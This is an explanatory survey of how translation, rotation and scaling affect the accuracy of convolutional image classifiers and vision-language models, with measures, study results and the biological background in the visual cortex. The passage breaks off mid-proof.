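# Geometric invariance in convolutional image classifiers: the effect of translation, rotation and scaling on accuracy, and the comparison with biological vision

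## What geometric invariance is and how it is measured

A recognition system is geometrically invariant if its output stays the same when the object in an image moves, turns or changes size. For example, an image classifier, a program that gives each image one label from a fixed list, should still label a photograph "dog" if the camera points slightly further left. Convolutional neural networks, for years the standard classifiers in computer vision, descend from the neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima modelled on cells in the visual cortex in 1980 and designed to respond to a written character in the same way wherever it appeared. Modern convolutional networks achieve this invariance only partly. Azulay and Weiss found in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) that shifting an image by a single pixel, too little for a person to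 notice, can change the label with a probability of up to 30%. Researchers disagree about the cause, and about whether human and monkey vision, which is also only partly invariant, has the same weaknesses.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an image, T for a transformation of it, and f for whatever a network computes from it. The function f is invariant to T if, for every image x,

f(Tx) = f(x).

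It is equivariant to T if, for every image x,

f(Tx) = T′f(x),

where T′ is a transformation of the output that depends on T but not on the image. Invariance is then the special case in which T′ does nothing. Some authors say "covariant" where others say "equivariant".

A function is equivariant to a shift if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount, and invariant if the output stays the same. For example, suppose a function adds to each pixel in a strip of eight the value of its right-hand neighbour, with the first pixel counting as the last one's neighbour. It turns [0,0,1,1,0,0,0,0] into [0,1,2,1,0,0,0,0]. If the bright patch moves one step to the right, the input becomes [0,0,0,1,1,0,0,0] and the output becomes [0,0,1,2,1,0,0,0], which is the same pattern one step over, so the function is equivariant. The sum of the eight outputs is 4 in both cases, so the sum is invariant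 and can't be used to tell where the patch was. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) say that confusing these two properties is one reason so many people thought convolutional networks were invariant by design.

T′ need not be the same kind of transformation as T. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) uses the example of the Sobel filter, which responds to changes of brightness from left to right. When the image turns by 180°, the filter's output map turns with it, but every sign is reversed. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) point out that if f loses no information, some T′ always exists, however scrambled the output is, because one can undo f, transform the image and apply f again. They therefore require that T′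 be simple, for example linear, and that the same T′ work for every image. Real networks satisfy f(Tx) = T′f(x) only approximately, and the usual measure of the error is the squared distance between the two sides, ‖f(Tx) − T′f(x)‖².

A program that labels every image "dog" is perfectly invariant, so invariance alone doesn't make a classifier useful. A useful classifier has to ignore changes that leave the correct label the same and respond to changes that alter it. Which changes alter the label depends on the task. In digit recognition, for example, turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9.

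### The parts of a convolutional classifier

A digital image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, one per colour. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, small grids of weights that are often three pixels by three. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and writes the sum of the products into the matching place in a new grid, the feature map. It then moves the filter along and repeats. A filter with negative weights on its left and positive weights on its right gives large sums wherever dark pixels lie to the left of bright ones. Because the layer uses the same weights at every position, an edge that moves by five pixels gives the same response five places further on, which is the equivariance of the eight-pixel strip in two dimensions.

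When a filter extends past the edge of the image, padding supplies the missing values, usually zeros and sometimes pixels from the opposite side. Zeros slightly break the translation symmetry because a feature near the edge has different surroundings from the same feature in the middle. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore call convolutional features equivariant to translation only "barring boundary and sampling effects".

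The layer then applies a nonlinearity to the filter's output, most often by replacing every negative number in the map with zero. Without this step, a stack of convolutional layers would be equivalent to one large linear filter. The nonlinearity acts on each number separately, so it preserves equivariance under shifts by whole pixels.

Pooling summarises small neighbourhoods of the map. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window, and average pooling takes the mean. The step by which the window moves is called the stride, and it is usually two. A stride of two keeps every second response and halves the map in each direction, which saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the original image. Convolutional layers can have a stride as well. With a stride of two, however, shifting the input does not always produce a shifted copy of the same output. *Making Convolutional Networks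 Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives a small example. Max-pooling [0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1] in windows of two with a stride of two yields [0,1,0,1], but shifting the signal by one place first yields [1,1,1,1]. Even the totals differ, 2 against 4. The cause is aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling a signal too coarsely for the detail in it.

A classifier stacks many such layers. VGG-16, an older network used in many of the experiments, has five pooling steps with a stride of two, so an input 224 pixels wide is reduced to maps 7 positions wide. A readout then turns these maps into a label. A fully connected readout has a separate weight for every feature at every position, so it treats "fur at the top left" and "fur at the bottom right" as unrelated evidence. Global average pooling first averages each map over all its positions and passes on one number per feature, which does not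 change so long as the map merely moves. ResNet-50, the other network that recurs in this literature, uses global average pooling. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), by Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, compares the two readouts on the same VGG-16 filters in a task with 160 classes. The fully connected version has 5,243,040 trainable weights and the averaging version has 82,080. The first number is about 64 times the second, as would be expected if the fully connected version kept a separate set of weights for each position on an 8 × 8 map.

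Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors on labelled images. In most of this work, these are the 1.2 million training photographs of ImageNet, which fall into 1,000 categories. Training usually includes data augmentation, which uses altered copies of the photographs, such as random crops. ImageNet has a further 50,000 photographs for validation, and most of the tests use images from this set.

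Later comparisons also include vision transformers. These models cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers with a code for its position added, and update each patch's list using weighted mixtures of all the others. Michaeli and Soudry explain in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) that this design does not guarantee invariance to shifts either, because a shift changes both the content of the patches and the position code that goes with each piece of content.

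### Four transformations

Put the origin at the centre of the picture and let (u, v) be the position of a point in it.

| Transformation | Where the point (u, v) goes | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by (a, b) | (u + a, v + b) | Translation by (−a, −b) |
| Rotation in the plane by θ | (u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ) | Rotation by −θ |
| Scaling by s | (su, sv) | Scaling by 1/s |
| Rotation in depth | Depends on the shape of the object | None from the picture alone |

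Translation, rotation in the plane and scaling lose no information on an unbounded plane with unlimited detail, because each has an inverse that restores the original exactly. Actual images are finite grids of pixels, on which only a few of these transformations are exact. Shifting an image by whole pixels or giving a square image a quarter turn only moves pixel values to new positions, which is why Schlesinger and colleagues use quarter turns in their tests on images. A 10° turn, a half-pixel shift or a change of size moves points to positions between pixels, so the software has to interpolate, usually by blending neighbouring pixels. Shrinking also merges several pixels into one, which removes fine detail that enlarging the image cannot restore.

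Translating an image leaves a gap at the edge, which experimenters fill in different ways. In a cyclic shift, the pixels that leave on one side return on the other. This suits mathematical analysis, but no camera produces such an image. In a realistic shift, new scene content enters instead, because experimenters move a crop window across a larger photograph. Other studies fill the gap with black, or tile the picture into a mosaic before moving it. The choice affects the results considerably. With a one-pixel shift, Azulay and Weiss found that one version of ResNet-50 changed its label on 6% of images when they moved a crop window, and on 20% when they shrank the photograph and moved it on a black background.

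Strictly, no transformation T that acts on images can describe rotation in depth. When a mug turns until its handle is hidden behind it, the second picture cannot in general be computed from the first, because it shows parts of the mug that were not visible before, and two mugs with identical fronts may have different backs. The transformation acts on the object instead, and invariance means that f gives the same answer for pictures of the object in both poses. A system can achieve this only with some knowledge of how such objects look from other sides. For shifts, rotations in the plane and changes of size, a designer can at least hope to build the symmetry into the network without any knowledge of the objects.

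### The measures

Exact invariance is all or nothing, so experiments report how often it holds. Let y be the correct label of image x, let T range over a set of allowed transformations (say, all shifts of up to three pixels), and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Let NN(x) be the image in a fixed collection whose features, the numbers that the network computes just before the label, lie closest to those of x. Four measures recur:

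- Accuracy under random transformation = the mean over x and T of 1[f(Tx) = y]
- Consistency = the mean over x and T of 1[f(Tx) = f(x)]
- Worst-case accuracy = the mean over x of the minimum over T of 1[f(Tx) = y]
- Nearest-neighbour stability = the mean over x and T of 1[NN(Tx) = NN(x)]

Consistency doesn't measure whether the label is right, so a classifier that labels every image "dog" scores 100%. Zhang measures consistency by comparing two randomly shifted copies of an image, while others compare a shifted copy with the original. Azulay and Weiss report the probability that the label changes, which is one minus consistency.

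Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right under every allowed transformation, so measuring it requires a search through those transformations. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) test every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 per image, within limits of about 10% of the image size and 30° of rotation. They also use a faster version that takes the worst result from a few random transformations. Because a grid search can miss failures between the points it tests, it can overestimate accuracy over the continuous range but not underestimate it. Worst-case accuracy is also hard to interpret unless the range is reported, since adding transformations can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged.

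How far apart these measures can lie is easiest to see with ten images and three shifts, A, B and C. Suppose the classifier labels all ten unshifted images correctly and then does the following:

| Images | Shift A | Shift B | Shift C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | right | right | right |
| 5, 6 | wrong | right | right |
| 7, 8 | right | wrong | right |
| 9, 10 | right | right | wrong |

Of the 30 shifted images, 24 keep their label, so consistency and accuracy under random transformation are both 80%. But only images 1 to 4 keep their label under all three shifts, so worst-case accuracy is 40%. If all six errors were on images 9 and 10, consistency would still be 80%, but worst-case accuracy would also be 80%. The gap between the two figures therefore depends on how the errors are spread, and a wide gap means that many images are each misclassified in a few positions. If the classifier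 instead gave image 1 the same wrong label in every position, shifted or not, consistency would stay at 80%, while accuracy under random transformation would drop to 70% and worst-case accuracy to 30%.

The nearest-neighbour measure comes from Shifman and Weiss's *Lost in Translation* (2024). They use it because other programs often take a network's features directly and ignore its label, and the features can change when the label does not. They shift an image slightly and check whether its closest match among 1,300 images of the same class stays the same. They also report a worst-case version of each measure, which they call adversarial robustness. It tests whether any allowed shift changes the network's original answer, right or wrong, so it measures worst-case consistency rather than worst-case accuracy.

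For ResNet-50 and realistic shifts of one pixel, they found that the label stayed the same in 94.5% of random trials, and that 86.5% of images kept their label under every allowed shift. The nearest neighbour stayed the same in 76% of random trials, and for only 46% of images under every shift. The 46% figure is the lowest and needs the most care, because 1,300 pictures from a single class may lie close together in feature space, and a small movement can then change which one is nearest. A sparser collection would presumably give a higher figure for the same network.

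### Trained and online invariance

These measures don't show where a network's invariance comes from. A network trained on dogs in every part of the image may recognise a new dog anywhere, which Biscione and Bowers call trained invariance. Online invariance, which is harder to achieve, is the ability to recognise a new object in places, sizes or orientations in which that object never appeared during training. People often do this effortlessly when an object they have just learned appears elsewhere in view.

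Biscione and Bowers tested whether a network can recognize objects in positions where it has not been trained on them. They trained a network on small pictures, 50 pixels wide, at the left edge of a black canvas 224 pixels wide, and then showed it the same pictures all over the canvas. Since the pictures were the same, any loss of accuracy had to come from their position. The ability may be built into the architecture, or the network may have acquired it earlier from other objects, and running the test on both untrained and pretrained networks allows these explanations to be compared. Azulay and Weiss make a related distinction between full translation invariance, which holds for any pattern, and partial invariance, which holds only for patterns like those in the training set. A high consistency score on ordinary ImageNet photographs is compatible with either.

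### The ventral stream

In this literature, the biological counterpart to a convolutional classifier is the ventral stream, a chain of areas along the occipital and temporal lobes of the primate brain that serves object recognition. Signals from the eye reach the cortex at area V1 and pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), whose parts are also called TEO and TE. In V1, simple cells respond to edges of a particular orientation at a particular position, and complex cells tolerate some change in that position (Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026, *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*). Further along, each cell responds to a larger part of the visual field (its receptive field) and to more complex shapes, such as curved pieces of outline in V4 and combinations of these in IT. According to *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*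 (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012), the brain processes an image well enough for recognition in under 200 milliseconds, despite changes in position, size and pose. Damage to IT can impair the ability to tell complex objects apart, but not every lesion study found a deficit, and only some of the studies required animals to recognize objects across changes in position, size or pose. Most recordings from single cells come from macaque monkeys. The likely human equivalent of IT lies in and around the lateral occipital cortex, but DiCarlo and colleagues do not regard the match as well established.

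## How far accuracy falls when images are shifted, rotated or resized

One small random shift or rotation usually leaves a classifier's answer unchanged, but for most images, a search through many shifts and rotations finds one that makes it wrong. Most of the detailed measurements date from 2017 to 2024, and newer networks have since replaced the ones tested, but any account of the causes still has to explain those results. There are fewer measurements from 2025 and 2026, and two of the main ones concern models that answer questions about images instead of choosing a label.

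### Random and worst-case changes

Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search on MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide), CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten categories, 32 pixels wide) and ImageNet (images 299 pixels wide). They used a small convolutional network ending in global average pooling for MNIST and ResNets for the other two. They rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. Black pixels filled the gaps left by these transformations. In the table, the "random" rows give accuracy under random transformation and the "worst" rows give worst-case accuracy over the grid, all in per cent.

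| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Random shift and rotation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst shift and rotation | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Random shift only | 98.6 | 88.5 | 73.2 |
| Worst shift only | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Random rotation only | 95.7 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Worst rotation only | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |

Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts on all three datasets, and combining the two lowered it more than either alone. On MNIST, the network classified 89.8% of the digits correctly under every shift and 71.0% under every rotation, so at least 60.8% must have passed both tests. But it classified only 26.0% correctly under every combination of shift and rotation. So for at least a third of the digits, the network failed only when the digit was shifted and rotated at the same time.

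A few random tries are enough to produce much of this drop in accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random transformations per image and kept the worst result, accuracy on ImageNet was 47.8%. If every image had the same 63.4% chance of being classified correctly on each try, only about 1% of images would have been classified correctly on all ten. The failures must therefore be concentrated in some of the images, including the quarter that the network misclassified before any transformation.

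The angles at which the ImageNet network failed were scattered, so it could classify a photograph correctly at one angle, wrongly a few degrees further on, and then correctly again. Most images had only a few failing points on the grid, though a significant fraction failed at a fifth of the points or more. The scatter also makes it hard to find failures by the usual method of following the slope of the network's error uphill. After 200 such steps, accuracy on ImageNet was 63.1%, almost the same as after a single random transformation. An explanation of these failures therefore has to account for their erratic pattern as well as the average harm from rotation.

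Shifting or rotating an image pushes part of it out of the frame, but this lost content can't account for the fall in accuracy on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on these padded images. Accuracy on ImageNet then fell from 73.6% to 15.4% under the worst transformation, a bigger fall than without padding. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 91.8% to 6.6%. Padding did help with shifts on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the worst shift was 83.4% instead of 66.2%, so lost content probably accounts for some of the original loss there.

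They also filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture. Networks trained with one kind of filling did significantly worse when tested with the other, even though the filling adds no new information about the object.

### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss made much smaller changes and did not search for the worst one. They took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and six ready-trained networks, three from each of two software libraries, Keras and PyTorch. They then compared each network's answers to two versions of a photograph that differed by one pixel, using four protocols:

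- **Crop.** They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
- **Black background.** They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black canvas, and moved it by one pixel.
- **Filled background.** They did the same but filled the canvas with weighted averages of nearby pixels from the photograph.
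- **Resizing.** They left the photograph in place on the black canvas and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

A person can't see the difference in any of the four cases. The networks often gave a different label, and how often depended heavily on the protocol:

| Network | Label changed, crop | Label changed, black background |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6% | 18% |
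| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 7% | 19% |

The two copies of ResNet-50 have the same basic architecture, but one changed its predicted label more than twice as often as the other when tested with crops, so architecture alone doesn't determine how often the label changes.

Some of these label changes could come from near-ties, where the network gives two labels almost equal probability and a slight disturbance swaps them. Azulay and Weiss therefore also measured how much the probability of the original top label changed. For the PyTorch ResNet-50, it changed by an average of 4 percentage points with crops and 8.6 points on the black background. These averages include all the photographs whose label stayed the same, so near-ties are unlikely to explain all the label changes.

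Azulay and Weiss argue that the black background triples the rate less because of the background itself than because of the size of the objects. Photographers tend to centre their subject and shoot it close up, and Azulay and Weiss found this bias to be almost extreme in ImageNet. Nearly all its pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are centred close-ups of the face. Training crops keep objects at roughly the sizes photographers chose, but shrinking a photograph to 100 pixels makes them much smaller than those in the training images. When Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded photograph, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time at sizes near 220 pixels, and about 30% of the time near 100 pixels for the more modern networks.

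A weakness of this test is that a smaller photograph also leaves more of the canvas black. Azulay and Weiss's other test avoids this problem by using only crops. For each photograph, they measured how similar its features were to those of its ten closest matches in the training set. The chance of a changed label was close to zero for photographs with very close matches and approached 30% for the least typical ones. Unusual photographs may simply be harder, so that the network is less sure of them and more likely to change its label. Azulay and Weiss found that a network's confidence also predicts stability, although the effect seemed weaker than that of typicality.

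The often-quoted 30% therefore applies to shrunken or unusual photographs. When an ordinary photograph was cropped in the usual way, most of the networks tested changed its label about 6% of the time. That is still a lot for a change nobody can see, especially since the shift was fixed in advance and not chosen to fool the network.

### Newer networks and larger shifts

Shifman and Weiss repeated the one-pixel test in 2024 with realistic shifts and newer models. They resized each photograph to 256 pixels, cut out a 224-pixel window and moved the window, using only photographs in which the object stayed fully in view. They tested a small (T) and a large (L) version of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022 built to compete with vision transformers. They also tested OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. The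 table gives the percentage of cases in which the result stayed the same after a one-pixel shift, with the ResNet-50 figures repeated for comparison.

| Model | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Nearest neighbour, random shift | Nearest neighbour, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 96.1 | 89.8 | 83.1 | 59.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
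| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |

Shifman and Weiss report that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of test images in state-of-the-art models. This figure comes from the last column of the table, where the worst shift changed the nearest neighbour for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. It does not measure how often the predicted label changes. Under a random one-pixel shift, every model in the table kept its label more than 94% of the time.

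The larger models do better than ResNet-50, though not uniformly. The worst one-pixel shift changed the predicted label of 13.5% of images with ResNet-50 and 5.6% with ConvNeXt-L. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion images, but its predicted labels were no more stable than ResNet-50's. This may be partly because Shifman and Weiss scored OpenCLIP's accuracy by a vote among nearest neighbours and used a trained linear readout for the other models. The sample was 1,000 images, so differences of one percentage point or less may also be due to chance.

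Stability falls as the shifts grow. At a shift size of nine pixels, a random shift left the label unchanged 91.6% of the time for ResNet-50 and 95.9% for DINOv2. Under the worst shift, the figures were 69.8% and 84.2%. The worst shift left the nearest neighbour unchanged for only 10% of images with ResNet-50 and 27% with DINOv2.

A more recent measurement covers larger shifts but uses an old network. In 2026, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues moved ImageNet photographs by up to 50 pixels in each direction and filled the gaps by tiling the picture. A VGG-16 with a fully connected readout lost an average of 9% of its performance. Because this is an average over shifts, it doesn't show how many images were misclassified in at least one position.

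All of these tests move the whole picture, but Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *SI-Score*, moved only the object. They cut out 614 objects, belonging to 62 classes, from photographs and pasted them onto 867 uncluttered backgrounds at the 441 positions of a 21 × 21 grid. They expressed a network's accuracy at each position as a percentage of its accuracy at its best position. Vision transformers kept more of their accuracy near the edges than convolutional networks with similar ImageNet scores. Yung and colleagues suggest that the zeros that pad the edges in convolutional layers may be responsible, since the transformers have no such padding.

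CLIP, the model trained on captioned images on which OpenCLIP is based, was also less sensitive to position than a standard ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy was over ten points higher. Higher accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore does not always come with more tolerance to shifts. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable at the outermost positions, where up to three quarters of the object could lie outside the frame, so the comparisons between networks are more informative than the size of the drop.

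### Changes of size

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that the standard way of training and testing networks makes the same object look larger in training than in testing. During training, the software cuts a random region out of each photograph and enlarges it to 224 pixels. During testing, it shrinks the whole photograph and takes a crop from the centre.

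The size of the mismatch follows from the settings. Let K_train be the width of the training crop, K_test the width to which the software resizes a test photograph before cropping it, and σ the width of the random training region as a fraction of the photograph's width. For a square photograph,

apparent size in the test / apparent size in training = σ × K_test / K_train.

The second factor, K_test / K_train, is about 1.15. The software draws σ between 0.28 and 1, with larger values more likely and an average of about 0.7. Objects in the test are therefore on average about 0.8 times as large as in training, and for some training crops the ratio is as low as a third.

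If this mismatch matters, a network should do better when the test images are somewhat larger than the training images. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at 224 pixels and tested it at other resolutions:

| Test resolution (pixels) | Object size relative to the standard test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.29 | 29.4 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 65.4 |
| 224 (standard) | 1.00 | 77.0 |
| 256 | 1.14 | 78.0 |
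| 288 | 1.29 | 78.4 |
| 320 | 1.43 | 78.3 |
| 384 | 1.71 | 77.7 |
| 448 | 2.00 | 76.6 |

Accuracy peaks at 288 pixels, where objects are 1.29 times as large as in the standard test. This is close to the calculated value, since cancelling a ratio of 0.8 requires enlarging objects 1.25 times. Doubling the resolution lowers accuracy by less than half a point, while reducing it to 128 pixels lowers accuracy by almost twelve points.

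The left end of this curve reflects more than the network's ability to recognize small objects, because shrinking an image also destroys detail and changes the numbers that reach the readout. At 224 pixels, global average pooling averages over a 7 × 7 map, but at 64 pixels the map is only 2 × 2. The share of averages that are exactly zero then rises from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the readout was not trained on such inputs. Touvron and colleagues point out that convolutional networks respond predictably to shifts but not to changes of scale, so they have to learn any tolerance to scale changes from data.

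Yung and colleagues tested object size separately from image size by pasting upright objects at the centre of the image, at sizes from 1% to 100% of its area in steps of one percentage point. They compared two versions of ResNet-50 that differed in normalisation, the step that keeps a layer's outputs in a standard range. One version computes this range over a batch of images (BatchNorm), and the other over groups of features within a single image (GroupNorm). The GroupNorm version was more accurate on small objects, and the BatchNorm version on objects that filled at least 40% of the image. A single accuracy score would not show this reversal, and in practice most objects fill less than 40% of the image. *SI-Score* takes its images from an earlier paper, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), which reports that accuracy becomes more even across sizes,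 positions and angles as the training set grows.

Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, compared 20 ImageNet classifiers, from ResNets to ConvNeXt and vision transformers, by shrinking their input images. For each network, the study records the smallest scale at which it keeps a fixed fraction of its normal accuracy. More accurate networks tolerated smaller images, with a correlation of −0.89 between accuracy and this smallest scale. The fitted line is

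smallest scale = 1.639 − 1.282 × accuracy,

so a network with 70% accuracy needs images at 74% of the normal scale, and one with 80% accuracy needs only 61%. The number of weights in the network added almost nothing to the prediction once accuracy was known.

These figures rank the networks but don't show how much accuracy each one loses, because Kirupakaran doesn't give the fraction of its accuracy that a network had to keep. The type of architecture made no significant difference, though with 20 networks in seven families the test could have detected only a large effect. The results for individual networks also need to be read with care, because Kirupakaran lists the transformer Swin-T as unusually tolerant even though, by the study's own definition, it needed larger images than its accuracy predicted.

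### Large rotations and unusual poses

The rotations discussed so far were within 30° and in the plane of the picture. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, covered the full circle and included rotation in depth. They took detailed 3D models of 17 objects, such as a fire engine, a park bench and a hammerhead shark, and rotated each about three axes in steps of two degrees. They showed each view on two natural backgrounds and a plain grey one, for a total of 27,540 images. They then tested 38 networks that were recent and competitive at the time, with training sets ranging from about a million to 3.6 billion images.

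Both convolutional networks and transformers were less accurate on poses more than 10° from upright than on poses closer to upright. The drop ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and averaged 29.5. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network trained on 300 million images with augmentation that included rotation, had the smallest drop. Networks trained on 3.6 billion images with only crops and flips did not beat it, so the size of the training set was not the only factor.

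Every network was least accurate when the object was rotated in depth by about 90°. At that angle, the best network misclassified a tank as a shield and a cannon as a harp or a guillotine. Presumably a quarter turn often points the object's top, underside or end at the camera, and photographs rarely show those views.

Some of these images don't show enough for anyone to identify the object. A jeep seen from below could be almost any car, and a hammerhead shark with its head out of sight looks like other sharks. The drop in accuracy therefore overstates the networks' failings, and only a comparison with people could show by how much. Abbas and Deny also kept only the 17 of about 30 objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, so accuracy started high and had more room to fall.

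When Abbas and Deny rotated the object in the plane and left the background upright, the same surfaces stayed visible, yet most networks did only slightly better than with rotation in depth. Hidden surfaces therefore can't be the main reason accuracy falls. Rotating the background along with the object helped the best networks and hurt most of the weaker ones. Abbas and Deny suggest that weaker networks use the upright background to help identify the object, while a mismatch between background and object makes the best ones less accurate.

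Abbas and Deny also shrank the objects to the smallest size they could still recognise. Shrinking alone severely reduced the accuracy of most networks but only slightly affected the best. Combining shrinking with random turns about all three axes lowered accuracy by 24.5 to 78.2 points compared with usual poses. For most networks, the probability of being right on a shrunken and turned object was about the product of the probabilities for shrinking and turning separately. A network that is right on 80% of shrunken objects and 70% of turned ones should therefore be right on about 56% of objects that are both. If this pattern extends to further changes, a network that is modestly weakened by each of several changes could still fail on most images that combine them.

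The networks lost less accuracy on real photographs. Abbas and Deny tested them on about 10,000 frames from videos that people had filmed while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks trained on very large datasets lost almost none. People who walk around an object film it from every side, but not upside down. The large drops therefore apply to poses that are rare in everyday photographs, though such poses could matter in an accident or when a robot is holding the object.

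### Models that answer questions about images

Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests on vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. These tests show whether much larger models and training sets have removed the problem, but they provide little evidence about convolution because the models are not convolutional classifiers.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, mildly altered images with cyclic sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of 30° in either direction and shrinking to 0.9 of the original size. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed its answer on 8% of the shifted copies, and 19% of images had at least one shift that changed it. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. Rotation changed 8% of the answers for both models, which newer ones have since replaced.

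GPT-4o's rate of changed answers was 8% for shifts, rotations and shrinking, which may mean that the same questions had two answers with nearly equal probability, so almost any change to the image could switch the answer. But near-ties don't explain every case. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, changed its answer about whether a picture contained two butterflies after a two-pixel shift, and its probabilities swung widely from one shift to the next. A few of the changes under rotation may also be correct, since the right answer to a question such as whether a squirrel is climbing up can depend on the angle.

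In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B, with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. The model changed its answer on 6.2% of shifted copies, 7.9% of rescaled ones and 12.2% of rotated ones. At least one shift changed the answer for 16.8% of images. Most of these changes would not show up in average accuracy, because they went both ways. Shifts, for example, turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones.

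The two studies disagree about whether larger models are more stable. Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but at least as sensitive as smaller ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that at least one shift changed the answer of the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL for 24% of images, compared with 17% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

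## The view that convolution and pooling make a network invariant

Many researchers were surprised that shifting an object can change the label a network assigns, because the design of convolutional networks seems to rule this out. If a network applies the same filters everywhere and then adds up their responses, moving the object should not change the label. This idea predates modern convolutional networks, and one can prove it under the right conditions.

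### From the visual cortex to shared weights

The biological part of the argument comes from *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, in which Hubel and Wiesel (1962) projected patterns of light onto a screen and recorded from 303 single cells in anaesthetised cats. They classified 233 as simple. A simple cell has separate regions in its receptive field where light excites or inhibits it, so a bar or edge has to fall in the right place. A small shift, or a turn of more than 5 to 10 degrees, usually weakened the response greatly.

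The other 70 cells were complex. One of them responded to a narrow horizontal bar anywhere in a field 3° across, although it fired when the light came on in the lower half and when it went off in the upper half. The bar had to be horizontal, so this cell tolerated changes in position but not in orientation.

In Hubel and Wiesel's model, simple cells feed complex cells, which feed cells that have larger receptive fields and respond to more elaborate features. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) simulates this hierarchy on a computer by alternating layers of S-cells, modelled on simple cells, with layers of C-cells, modelled on complex cells. All the S-cells in a plane have the same input weights at different positions, so when a pattern moves, another S-cell in the plane responds to the same feature. Each C-cell receives input from a group of neighbouring S-cells and responds strongly if at least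 one of them does, so it keeps responding when the feature moves a little. Three pairs of S-cell and C-cell layers reduce a 16 × 16 input to 24 C-cells, each covering the whole input.

Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, at random positions. Each digit then activated a single C-cell in the last layer, whose response was "not affected by the pattern's position at all". Slight changes in size and shape did not affect the response either. The test was small, and with all ten digits the network worked only when Fukushima adjusted its parameters carefully. Fukushima acknowledged that Hubel and Wiesel's model was not entirely correct, since some complex cells receive signals that have not passed through simple cells.

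Yann LeCun and colleagues kept the shared weights but learned them from labelled examples. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), they obtained a feature map by scanning the image with a single artificial neuron. Earlier work had set the weights of the first few layers by hand, but they learned every weight by back-propagation, which uses the errors at the output to calculate how to change each weight. Sharing weights leaves far fewer to learn, and an edge detector learned in one part of the image works in every other part.

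### The proof

Let S shift an image x by d pixels, so that (Sx)(p) = x(p − d) at every position p. A layer L with a stride of one applies the same rule g to a small window around each position:

(Lx)(p) = g(the values x(p + q) for all q in the window).

The rule can be a filter followed by a nonlinearity, or the maximum over the window. For the shifted image,

(LSx)(p) = g(the values x(p + q − d)) = (Lx)(p − d) = (SLx)(p).

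Shifting the image before the layer therefore has the same effect as shifting the layer's output. The next layer then receives a shifted input and produces a shifted output, and so on through any number of layers. If r(p) is one of the final maps for the original image, the map for the shifted image is r(p − d), and

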